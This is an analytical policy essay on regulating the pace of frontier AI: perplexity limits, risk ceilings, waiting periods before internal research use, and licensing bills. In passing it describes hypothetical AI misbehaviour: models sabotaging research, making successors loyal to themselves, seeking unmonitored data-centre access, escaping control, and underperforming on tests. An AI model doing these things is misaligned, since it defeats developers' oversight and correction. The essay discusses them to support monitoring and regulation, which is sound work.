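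OpenAI's figures are all below 1, which is possible because they are values of L, whose minimum is 0. Perplexity itself can't fall below 1, the value for a model that gives every correct token a probability of 100 per cent. The essay labels the figures "log-perplexity", and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* also says that OpenAI tracks the logarithm. The table below converts the figures to ordinary perplexity and to the typical probability the model gives the correct token (the geometric mean, which equals 1 divided by the perplexity).

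| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability | Ability that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Later models | Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | Above 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| Model that OpenAI gave open mathematical problems | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Groundbreaking mathematical results |
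| Next window | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% | Unknown |

Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the pace of 2022 to 2025, but less than five months at the pace Cotra and Denain calculate for 2026. Pachocki thinks progress could be faster still, because AI might produce many advances in pretraining methods in quick succession as soon as 2027, much as it recently did in mathematics.

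He therefore wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. The standard would state in advance what they have to achieve, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, the systems that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Further limits would follow, so how fast new models succeeded one another would depend on how quickly safety research reached each milestone. He also wants developers to have shared norms for evaluating models in the next window, and for testing the safety cases behind them, by the time they first use those models. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki set no first limit and no date. He does not propose the window of 0.68 to 0.70 as the first limit, though it is an obvious candidate.

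He concedes four weaknesses. The first is that developers use different test sets and training data, which makes their results hard to compare. OpenAI's figures come from its own codebase, and a company that trains on less code of that kind might score worse without being behind in general. Developers' tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, can also differ. Suppose one tokenizer splits a 4,000-byte file into 1,000 tokens and another splits it into 1,250. If a model using the first has an average error of 0.76 per token and a model using the second has 0.608, both have a total error of 760, but the second looks far better because its error is averaged over more tokens.

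Dividing the total by the number of bytes would remove this distortion. Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft's AI division, suggests such a measure, bits per byte, in a statement that thezvi reproduces in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Microsoft has already made one direct comparison, testing its MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's data, with OpenAI's permission and using the same tokenizer. It reported 0.819, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily create a shared test set for all frontier companies.

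Pachocki also concedes that perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about. He matches abilities to perplexity levels only in hindsight, and says nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which level. Perplexity and ability have improved together, but as thezvi points out, almost everything about these models improves over time. The published numbers come from only 13 models, nearly all of which changed in other ways too. They are a reason to expect new abilities at 0.70, but not a reason to think 0.71 is safe.

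The most serious weakness is that perplexity doesn't measure progress outside pretraining. Chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do but doesn't lower its perplexity. thezvi observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar scores, so a perplexity limit would have captured almost none of the progress between them. Larsen and colleagues think post-training alone may already be enough to turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build even smarter AI despite the cap.

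Finally, nobody knows the lowest possible score. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model could not reach 0. If this floor were 0.30, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove about 13 per cent of the avoidable error. If it were 0.60, the same fall would remove about 38 per cent. Limits set at equal intervals could therefore permit larger and larger jumps in ability. To prevent this, the intervals would have to shrink as models neared the floor.

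Larsen and colleagues add that developers could game the measure. They give the deliberately absurd example of a capable model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero. Auditors would easily notice that, but subtler tricks might be hard to distinguish from legitimate choices of data or training method. Auditors would need to read the training code and datasets, and perhaps train the model further to see what it can really do.

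They also warn that developers would keep improving their methods under the cap, and that a company could use those improvements to catch up quickly once the cap ended. They would prefer to limit research on pretraining methods too. They still support the proposal, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance, because it would slow development and create a standard that others could extend. That position seems right for a first limit, as long as nobody treats slow progress in perplexity as proof of slow progress overall.

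### "People must remain in control of the future"

On 30 November, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement in which Altman and Brockman put the idea more broadly. Their first principle is that there should be limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. They think these limits should apply even if developers align AI perfectly, because people may be unable to control something vastly beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and human abilities grow.

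Their second principle is that developers should have to show they have sufficient safeguards before crossing each capability threshold. For the first threshold, they would require developers to show that people can monitor the model. They describe perplexity as "our closest approximation of model IQ" and would use it alongside other, unnamed evaluations.

The principles are harder to combine than they first appear, because a limit relative to people requires a scale on which people also have a score, and perplexity is a poor one. A person who can't guess the next token of a program may still be an excellent programmer. Perplexity can therefore show that one model is ahead of another without showing how far either is ahead of people.

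The statement also gives no number, date or enforcer, and does not specify who would decide whether a developer's safeguards are sufficient. Altman and Brockman acknowledge that interpreting the standards will take judgement. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the proposal a high-level idea and said "the details will matter a lot". Anthropic has said it prefers capability evaluations, but according to thezvi it has not named a specific measure either.

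### Risk

A rule could also refer directly to the chance and size of the harm. Suppose assessors estimate that, without safeguards, there is a 2 per cent chance each year that someone will use a model for a major cyberattack. If safeguards stop nine attempts in ten, the chance falls to 0.2 per cent, below a ceiling of 0.5 per cent. If attackers later get around some safeguards and only seven attempts in ten fail, the chance rises to 0.6 per cent, and the developer exceeds the ceiling without having changed the model.

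Of the three triggers, only a risk trigger takes safeguards, access and the number of users into account. It would also give developers a good reason to invest in safety, since better protection would let them move faster, whereas a computation or capability threshold would stop careful and careless companies at the same point.

Nobody knows the probabilities, because major AI catastrophes have no track record from which to estimate their frequency. Two competent assessors could easily differ tenfold. In the example, a tenfold error would turn 0.2 per cent into 2 per cent, far more than the margin between passing and failing. Much of the evidence also comes from the developer, which knows its own safeguards best and has the most to gain from a low estimate. In practice, the decision would depend on whose estimate the regulator believed, so a numerical ceiling would be less precise than it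 looked, whether it applied to each model or to each month.

Assessors can judge risk without quantifying it. METR evaluated whether GPT-5 or its near successors posed a risk of catastrophic loss of control, combining capability tests with monitoring and OpenAI's answers to a checklist. Such assessments are useful for deciding what a developer may do with a particular model, but they take time and expertise, so a regulator needs a simpler way to choose which models to assess.

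### Combining the triggers

| Trigger | When the result is available | Accuracy | Ease of gaming | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Before training | Low, and falling as methods improve | Moderate: gains can come from outside the counted run | High, with access to chip records |
| Perplexity | During pretraining | Good for pretraining, none for later gains | Moderate: developers can distort the score | Moderate: needs a shared test set and access to the model |
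| Composite index | Mostly after training | Good for general ability, until the tests saturate | Moderate: models can underperform | Moderate: needs access and new tests |
| Task length | Mostly after training | Uncertain for real work and very long tasks | Moderate: models can underperform or cheat | Low to moderate: long tasks are costly |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Mostly after training | High for known dangers, none for unknown ones | Moderate: models can underperform | Low to moderate: needs specialists and safeguards off |
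| Estimated risk | Provisional before use, revised afterwards | Potentially highest, but very uncertain | High: the result depends on assumptions | Low |

A regulator could use the simpler measurements to decide when to make the more difficult ones. A developer would have to declare any planned run above 10²⁵ FLOP before starting it. During pretraining, auditors would check the perplexity of saved copies, and training would stop if the perplexity fell to the agreed limit. After post-training, the auditors would test the model's general and dangerous capabilities, and a risk assessment would then determine whether the developer could use the model internally or release it.

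How the conditions combine matters more than their order. Suppose a computation threshold and a capability test each catch 90 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flag 20 per cent of harmless ones. If the limit applies only when both conditions hold, it catches 81 per cent of the dangerous models and flags 4 per cent of the harmless ones. If either condition is enough, it catches 99 per cent but flags 36 per cent. These figures assume that the two measurements fail independently, which is optimistic because a distilled model that had learned to underperform on the capability test could escape both.

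A computation filter followed by capability tests covers fewer models than a limit that either condition can trigger, because a model must meet both. Models below the computation threshold are never tested, even though distillation and better methods will make more and more of them capable. The regulator could lower the threshold regularly, but it would then have to test many harmless models. Or it could require a short capability test for every new model from a frontier developer, whatever its size, and reserve the full examination for those that came close to the frontier. The second option seems better for a rate limit, because there are few frontier developers and a computation threshold would miss a small successor that matches their best models.

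## How would a mandatory waiting period work?

Once a model counts as a new generation, a waiting period is the simplest requirement a regulator can impose. Nobody has to decide whether the model is safe, and the developer knows from the start when the wait will end. Whether the rule slows how fast models follow one another depends mostly on which use of the model it delays.

### Three clocks

The most familiar kind of wait runs from the end of training to public release. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed that developers share new models with a standards body for review up to 30 days before release. Marcus quotes him in *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI* as adding that models might later have to pass the review to enter the US market. Outsiders can do useful work in 30 days. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a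 think tank, mention the US government's 30-day early access programme, which lets defenders find and patch software flaws before attackers get the same capabilities.

A waiting period before release would not restrict how a company uses a new model internally. Fist and Khan write that companies already appear to use their best models internally for weeks or months before releasing them, and a longer delay could widen the gap between what a company has and what everyone else has. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* does not count release delays as pacing, because they don't slow the growth of capabilities.

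Another waiting period could run from the end of training to the model's first use in building successors. This would directly delay recursive self-improvement. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, OpenAI raised the share of its computing power devoted to writing internal AI code a hundredfold in six months. A model that does so much of the work could also quietly damage it, for instance by altering numbers in an experiment or steering researchers toward dead ends. Testing the model during its first weeks gives the developer a chance to notice such behaviour before the model influences its successor.

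A rule could also set a minimum gap between one training run and the next. Anthropic imposed such a gap on itself when it moved the start of its next pretraining run from November to January. A gap slows progress made by people as well as by AI, but researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime and start the next run from a stronger position. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, decides against blocking further training, partly for this reason and partly because developers would save fewer checkpoints (copies of a model in training) for testers to examine.

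### From 14 days to nine months

The main proposals of late 2026 delay the use of new models in AI research. Amodei notes that recursive self-improvement is a matter of degree. Anthropic has for years used AI models for mundane jobs such as writing code to filter data. He thinks full automation would be dangerous and may soon be possible, so the law needs to draw a line somewhere between the two.

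Amodei suggests a waiting period of "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", in a passage quoted in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). During that time, a developer could not use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. There would be narrow exceptions for safety work, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Amodei compares the wait to the control rods in a nuclear reactor, which slow the chain reaction without necessarily stopping it.

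Anthropic has adopted a shorter waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable, though it may use it for alignment, security and other safety work. Amodei calls this an experiment and says Anthropic may lengthen the delay. He argues that even a short delay prevents a new model from being used immediately to develop the next generation, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

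The nine-month rule from AI Futures Project is much stricter, since it would keep any model less than nine months old out of AI research. One reason for the rule is that it would delay when a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its goals. Another is that the public would probably get each model before the developer used it in AI research, which reverses the current order and gives society more time to respond. The group presents nine months as a best guess.

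Most critics of Amodei's proposal think the waiting period is too short. Lifland, who works at AI Futures Project, likes the mechanism but wants a longer period. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) calculate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by only about four months, and compare this with the extra year or two Amodei hopes to gain.

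Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the law would protect the leaders. Anthropic can afford government testing, an embedded evaluator and a 60-to-90-day wait, while a company trying to reach the frontier would bear the same burden with far less money. Whether the wait protects the leaders depends on what "significantly greater" is measured against. If regulators compare each model with the same company's last one, a challenger has to wait after every step, even while catching up. If they compare it with the best model from any company that has already completed its wait, the challenger faces no wait until it passes the leader. The second baseline is fairer to challengers, but it lets several companies reach the frontier quickly and at about the same time.

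### The arithmetic of waiting

Suppose a developer needs g months to build a generation and must then wait w months before the new model can start on the next. A full cycle takes g + w months, so

generations per year = 12 / (g + w)

Adding a wait of w months to a development cycle of g months reduces the number of generations a year from 12/g to 12/(g + w), a cut of w/(g + w). A three-month wait cuts the rate by 20 per cent for a developer with a twelve-month cycle (from 1 generation a year to 12/15 = 0.8) and by 75 per cent for a developer with a one-month cycle (from 12 to 12/4 = 3).

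| Time to build a generation | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 6 months | 2 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.80 |
| 2 months | 6 | 4.9 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| 1 month | 12 | 8.2 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Almost none | No limit | 26 | 6.1 | 4.1 | 1.3 |

The bottom row shows the case where AI models build their successors almost instantly, so only the waiting period limits the pace. A single line of models could then pass through at most about 26 generations a year with a 14-day wait, six with a 60-day wait and four with a 90-day wait.

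A waiting period is therefore a small burden while development is slow and a large one once it is fast. AI Futures Project counts this as an advantage, because people who doubt that AI will greatly accelerate research have less reason to oppose the rule. But the wait also gains little time at first. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) would therefore combine it with a cap on computation, which slows research immediately.

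For review to keep up, the wait plus the time needed to build a model must be at least as long as the review. If a review takes four months and a developer needs two months to build a model, the wait must be at least two months. If the building time falls to one month, the wait must be at least three months, and if it falls to almost nothing, the wait must be about four months. Ninety days would then be too short, so the agency's power to extend the wait may matter more than the number of days in the original law.

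All these figures are calculated as if work on the next generation stops during the wait, but under the actual proposals it would continue. Gould and Bostock's main objection is that research carries on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. A developer could keep finishing a model every two months, but the AI helping to build each one would be w months older than it would have been without the wait.

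How much this matters depends on how quickly models improve. Suppose the length of the tasks they can complete doubles every four months. A model 14 days behind the newest one can then handle tasks 92 per cent as long. This falls to 71 per cent at 60 days, 60 per cent at 90 days and 21 per cent at nine months. On this assumption, Anthropic's current rule is a minor inconvenience to its researchers, while the nine-month rule would deprive them of most of what the newest models can do.

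Much of the work also doesn't depend on AI. Tech Trenches reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and attributed around 80 per cent of the speed-up to the company's own use of AI. If those figures are right, a complete ban on AI assistance would reduce the speed from 2 to 1.2 times the old rate, a cut of 40 per cent. A waiting period that only made developers use an older AI assistant would reduce it by less. This calculation is rough, because METR's estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.3 to 3 times, and the effect would grow if AI took over more of the research.

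The formula counts generations but does not limit how much each one improves on the last. Twelve steps a year that each improve a model by 26 per cent produce a 16-fold gain, and so do four steps that each double it. A developer that faces a long wait after every step has a reason to make each step as large as it can, and large steps are the hardest to review.

One remedy would be to make the wait proportional to the gain in capability. If a developer had to wait 20 days for every point a new model gained on an agreed capability index, a single line of models could not gain more than about 18 points a year, however the developer divided the gains among releases. This would turn the waiting period into a limit on capability growth, but it would require measuring capability much more precisely than a fixed wait does.

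### Ways around the wait

If the waiting period starts when training ends, the developer has a reason not to end training. The company could keep a training run formally open for months while its researchers worked with the checkpoints. Starting the period at the first checkpoint would not help, because the wait could end before the model has its final abilities. If training takes 100 days and the first checkpoint appears on day 10, a 60-day wait ends on day 70.

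annawang's proposal avoids both problems by banning use until the developer has taken a specific step. No one may use a checkpoint internally, except for safety testing, until a set number of days after the developer files its hash with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from the model's exact weights (its parameters). It doesn't reveal the weights, but changing even one of them produces a different hash. The developer gains nothing by filing late, since the wait only begins then, and it can't substitute a better model afterwards. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems appear only in long tasks or among large groups of agents and take longer to find.

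Training can continue during the wait, but each improved checkpoint must complete its own wait before anyone uses it. That could delay an urgent repair, so annawang would let the auditor release one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific emergency, such as a harmful model already causing damage. To keep harmless models out of the system, the rule covers a family of models only when one of its checkpoints is substantially more capable than the last model to complete a wait, so small improvements can add up to trigger the rule.

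Amodei's wording bars a waiting model from improving any future frontier model, not just those in its own line. If the rule covered only a model's own line, a company with two lines could comply without being delayed. Model A1 could help build B2 on the day A1 was finished, and B2 could then help build A2. Under Amodei's wording, a 90-day wait means that when each model helps build the next, each step takes at least 90 days. The chain therefore can't grow by more than about four models a year, no matter how many lines a company has.

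Extra lines could still overwhelm the reviewers. Three lines staggered 30 days apart could bring a new model into research use every month. If that is too many, the regulator can add a company-wide waiting period, so that no model enters research use within 90 days of the company's previous one.

The exemption for safety work is harder to police. A technique that helps a model find errors in its own code makes it both safer and a better programmer. AI Futures Project expects most research to have both effects. For a related rule that would reserve computation for safety research, it suggests that companies publish the results and most of the code. The same condition could apply to exempt work during a wait. A company that did capabilities research under the exemption would then fund the research alone but share the benefit with its competitors. But the company may keep its most advanced code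 out of safety experiments to avoid publishing it, which would make the experiments less relevant.

annawang's exemption is narrower than Anthropic's, because it covers tests of the new model but not research that the model does. Inspectors would still face borderline cases, but they could usually tell whether the model was the subject of an experiment or was running it. The cost is that the newest model could not help with alignment or security, the work that the delay is supposed to make time for. A reasonable compromise would be to allow testing freely and other safety work only on condition of publication.

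A developer could also have another company use the model on its behalf, for example to generate training data and sell it back. To address this problem under limits on computation, AI Futures Project proposes that developers agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on their customers' data. The same agreement would suit a waiting period equally well.

Ordinary public release creates a similar gap, even without any intent to evade. If Anthropic released a new model on the third day of its 14-day wait, a rival could immediately use it for AI research, while Anthropic could not. elifland and romeo distinguish a lag that applies only to internal use from a uniform lag that also delays outside use. A uniform lag would close the gap, but it would also delay access for customers who have nothing to do with AI research, and the public would no longer get the model first. A better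 law would bar every frontier developer from using any company's model for AI research during that model's waiting period.

Finally, the new model could write training examples for an older model that has already completed its wait. The older model would then do the research with much of its successor's ability. One remedy is to impose the same wait on any model trained on a waiting model's outputs. Another is to define the lag by capability instead of age, an option that elifland and romeo mention. Developers could then use only models no more capable than those they had trained, say, nine months earlier. An old model with a minor repair would pass this test, but one that had learned a great deal from its successor would not.

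The older model might also read the new one's plans and notes without being trained on them. To prevent this, the rule would have to keep a waiting model's outputs inside the test environment. Testers would still remember good ideas they had seen, so some knowledge would leak out, but the effect would be small compared with that of thousands of copies of the model working on research directly.

### The records an auditor would need

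Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the company keeps to its 14-day wait. Amodei's essay allows for an evaluator to judge what counts as safety work, but it does not say that anyone checks the wait, logs which jobs used the new model or publishes the log.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe a log of every job a company runs on its chips, recording the user, the model, the data and the number of GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip). They designed it for limits on computation, but suggest it could also verify a delay in using new models. An auditor would check that every job using a model still in its waiting period was a test or other exempt work. The auditor would also compare the total GPU-hours in the log with what the company's chips could have supplied, since a shortfall might mean that some jobs were missing.

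| Point to establish | Useful records |
|---|---|
| The date the wait began | The model's hash, with the date the auditor received it |
| The model's work during the wait | The log of jobs, including their purpose |
| The people and programs with access to it | Access records for the weights and for the test environment |
| The models that helped build its successor | The history of code changes, with the model behind each one, and the origin of all training data |
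| Use through other companies | Contracts, payments and deliveries of data |
| The nature of exempt work | Published results and code, and the auditor's copy of anything withheld |

Dean and Larsen argue that a basic log would not be reliable enough if companies had strong reasons to cheat, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent. That error may be acceptable for a cap on computation, but it is more serious for a waiting period, because a company with 100,000 chips could run a forbidden model on 6,000 of them without a noticeable discrepancy in the total. Records of who had access to the weights therefore matter more here than an exact count of GPU-hours.

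Auditors may also have trouble getting these records. Zvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic and OpenAI have not given their embedded evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. A company's history of code changes and the origin of its training data are among the things it would most want to keep secret.

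Even with complete records, testers might find a serious fault on day 59 of a 60-day wait, and under a plain waiting period the developer could still start using the model two days later. Amodei's version would let an agency extend the wait, but the agency would have to act in time. By contrast, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a process in which a model moves from research to internal deployment, and from there to external deployment, only after a safety review.

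## How would approval of each generation work?

Under a waiting period, a new model goes into use when the time runs out, whatever the tests have found. Under a licence, the developer may not take the next step until a reviewer has accepted its evidence. Most proposals from 2026 are weaker than a licence, because they would let a government block a model but would not make the developer ask permission first. If officials were too overworked or undecided to act, a model would go ahead under these proposals, whereas a licence requirement would hold it back.

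### The steps of a licence

To use a new model, B, for its own research, a developer would submit an application that identifies the exact weights and lists the intended uses and safeguards. Most of the evidence would come in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case splits a broad claim into smaller ones that a reviewer can test. For example, to show that B won't secretly damage the research, the developer might claim that B never attempts sabotage in realistic tests, and that monitors catch 95 per cent of attempts when engineers instruct a copy of B to try. The reviewer could rerun both experiments and check whether the argument omits anything, such as evidence that B didn't know it was being tested.

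A good safety case also covers unexpected events. AI Futures Project thinks companies may need contingency plans in case a training run produces a more capable model than expected, or in case they catch a model trying to gain unmonitored access to a data centre. They may also need internal rules strong enough to convince assessors that managers would follow the plans.

The reviewer can then accept the application, refuse it, ask for more evidence or attach conditions. Conditions might limit the number of copies, require monitoring of everything the model does, or set an expiry date for the permission. A permission to train could state the model's expected range of capability, and the developer would have to return to the reviewer if the model exceeded that range.

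The reviewer must also be able to withdraw permission. AI Futures Project gives the example of a company that catches its model trying to make the next model loyal to itself. Slowing down would probably help, but the urgent step is to take the model out of use until the company has a fix.

A developer might need permission at up to three points for each generation:

| Permission | Evidence available | What a refusal prevents | What remains possible |
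|---|---|---|---|
| To train | A plan, a forecast, the company's security and its record with earlier models | The creation of the model | Further work with older models |
| To use internally | Tests of the model and trials of the monitoring | Use in the company's own research | Theft of the weights |
| To release | The same tests, trials of safeguards against misuse and a record of internal use | Use by customers | Use inside the company |

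Requiring permission to train prevents the most, but the decision rests on the weakest evidence. That permission also shouldn't automatically cover post-training, which can turn an unremarkable base model into a very capable one. A regulator could require a new safety case, based on tests of the pretrained model and its latest checkpoints, before large-scale reinforcement learning begins or continues.

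### The companies' proposals

In June 2026 Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models to aircraft, which the US Federal Aviation Administration regulates. It proposed that a qualified third party should test every model above a computation threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the tests showed an unacceptable risk. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* summarises the accompanying framework, which would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

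Anthropic later turned the framework into a draft bill and shared it privately with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the government could block a model only if officials could foresee it soon causing a disaster, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or losses above $1 billion. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. This list omits automated research, the fourth risk in the June essay and the one most closely tied to how quickly models follow one another. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model.

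Amodei's outline of 30 November goes much further. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that a company would have to complete a risk assessment every time it began training a frontier model or deployed one internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would carry out mandatory tests, and the government could block internal training and deployment as well as release. Amodei also wants to require companies to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Such thresholds come close to approval of each generation, depending on who decides whether a company has met them.

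OpenAI has also asked for binding federal rules. Its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), outlines the company's blueprint in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. The blueprint includes common tests, independent assessment, incident reporting and shared measures of progress toward recursive self-improvement. Lehane writes that safety should come first if developers can't meet certain safety bars without slowing capability growth. He wants governments to set those bars, but the elements he lists don't include a licence. OpenAI applied something similar to GPT-6 Astra, which had to go through an alignment evaluation before broader internal deployment, but the company ran that evaluation itself and stood to gain from a pass.

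### The bills in Congress

At least one bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would require approval. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. Companies would then need government authorization to develop or distribute certain advanced models, and approval before deploying them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would inspect the models and could order a company to modify or disable them. The bill is still in committee.

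The other main bills would give officials emergency powers. The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in June, has 11 co-sponsors from both parties and would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Representative Ted Lieu's planned AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown only after a system has caused certain catastrophic incidents. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that Senate negotiators were also drafting a power to block unsafe models, combined with a duty of care for AI companies.

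| Proposal | Stages covered | Who decides | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft bill | Release or use | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The model proceeds |
| Amodei's November outline | Training, internal use and release | The government | The model probably proceeds after testing |
| FRONTIER Act | Development, internal use and release | The Secretary of Commerce | The model proceeds |
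| AI Kill Switch Act | Systems already running | The Secretary of Homeland Security | The system keeps running |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Development and release | A new federal department | The model waits |

The midterm elections improved the prospects for some of these bills. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the new Democratic majorities at 259 or more in the House and 56 in the Senate. It also cites a report that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act to add audits for recursive self-improvement, and may go ahead without Obernolte. But Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Newsweek that the Trump administration would veto anything Congress passed. If every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican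 senators.

### A ceiling on monthly risk

AI Futures Project proposes licensing a company's operations as a whole instead of each model. Several outside assessors, each with employee-level access, would estimate the risk the company would create over a coming period. The government would take a weighted average of the estimates, with the same weights for every company, and require the result to stay below a ceiling.

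The group's example is about 1 per cent a month. It imagines that unrestricted development would take 1.5 years to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at almost all cognitive tasks, with a 75 per cent chance of an irreversible AI takeover along the way. The assessors think the rule could cut this to around 40 per cent while keeping the United States ahead of China. Three companies operating for 18 months make 54 company-months, and a 1 per cent risk in each adds up to

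1 − 0.99⁵⁴ ≈ 42 per cent

The calculation assumes that development still takes 18 months. If the rule lengthened development to 30 months, the same monthly ceiling would allow a total risk of about 60 per cent (1 − 0.99⁹⁰), and keeping the total at 40 per cent would require a monthly ceiling of about 0.6 per cent. A fourth company operating for the original 18 months would raise the total to just over 50 per cent. A regulator therefore needs to limit total risk as well as monthly risk, or a slowdown could prolong the danger without reducing it.

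AI Futures Project concedes that its risk ceiling of 1 per cent a month is enormously high. The FAA allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. The ceiling works out to about 14 in a million per hour, which is some 14,000 times as high, and the outcome would be far worse. The group still thinks companies might struggle to stay below the ceiling when AI is advancing quickly.

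The ceiling is appealing because it lets companies choose how to reduce risk. They could even agree to use safer AI methods that are ten times less efficient, since this would lower the estimate for each of them. But the average is easy to sway. If three equally weighted assessors estimate 0.2, 0.5 and 2.6 per cent, the average is 1.1 and the company must cut back. If the company persuades the most worried assessor to lower their estimate to 2.2, the average falls to 0.97 and the company may carry on. AI Futures Project expects companies to apply this kind of pressure and says it is hard to build an institution that can resist it.

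### Powers that governments already have

In the European Union, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the computation threshold for systemic risk, but it doesn't need permission to train or release the model. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can evaluate a particular model, ask the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model from the European market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

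American states have mostly required disclosure. Amodei classes Illinois's SB 315, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as transparency legislation, and none of them makes a developer wait for a regulator to approve its model. California's SB 813, which had passed the legislature when OpenAI endorsed it in September, would create a process for designating independent organisations qualified to assess AI risks. A future licensing law could use such organisations as reviewers.

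China comes closest to a release licence. Under rules from 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service able to influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities, who in practice vet the service before launch. The rules don't cover models that a company develops and uses without offering them to the public in mainland China. They also focus heavily on political content, which has little to do with whether a model could help build a dangerous successor.

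None of these laws caps the number of generations a developer may produce in a year or the growth in their capability.

The United States can hold up a model for weeks without a licensing law, as it did when export controls led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 in the summer of 2026. But export controls are meant to restrict who gets a technology, so complying with them doesn't establish that a model is safe to use within the United States or in its developer's own research. OpenAI then had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 because officials judged it similarly capable. One decision can therefore become an informal threshold for the next, without a published standard that later applicants could plan around.

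### When a queue becomes a rate limit

Suppose an agency can finish one review every three months and receives an application every month. If silence means refusal, four models proceed in the first year and eight wait. The agency's staffing would then limit releases to four models a year, a number the legislature never chose. The twelfth application would wait 25 months for a decision, and by then the developer would probably no longer want to release the model.

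If models are approved automatically when the agency misses its deadline, all twelve can proceed, eight of them unreviewed. The developer then gains from anything that keeps the agency busy, including extra applications. Reviews can still help if the agency chooses the four models well. If three of the twelve are dangerous, choosing at random would on average select only one of them, while a short capability test of every model might identify all three.

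A sensible rule would treat silence as consent for a model only slightly more capable than the last approved one, and as refusal for a large advance. Each developer could have only one large advance under review at a time, so none could reserve places in the queue for models that barely exist.

Separate permissions to train, use and release would make the shortage worse. Even an agency that could make twelve decisions a year could take only four generations through all three stages in that time. Amodei worries about the same problem in medicine, where a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European regulatory process. He expects AI to produce more new drugs than the system can handle. His remedies include replacing some slow experiments with AI simulations. AI could also help review AI models, but the agency would then need to trust the AI reviewer.

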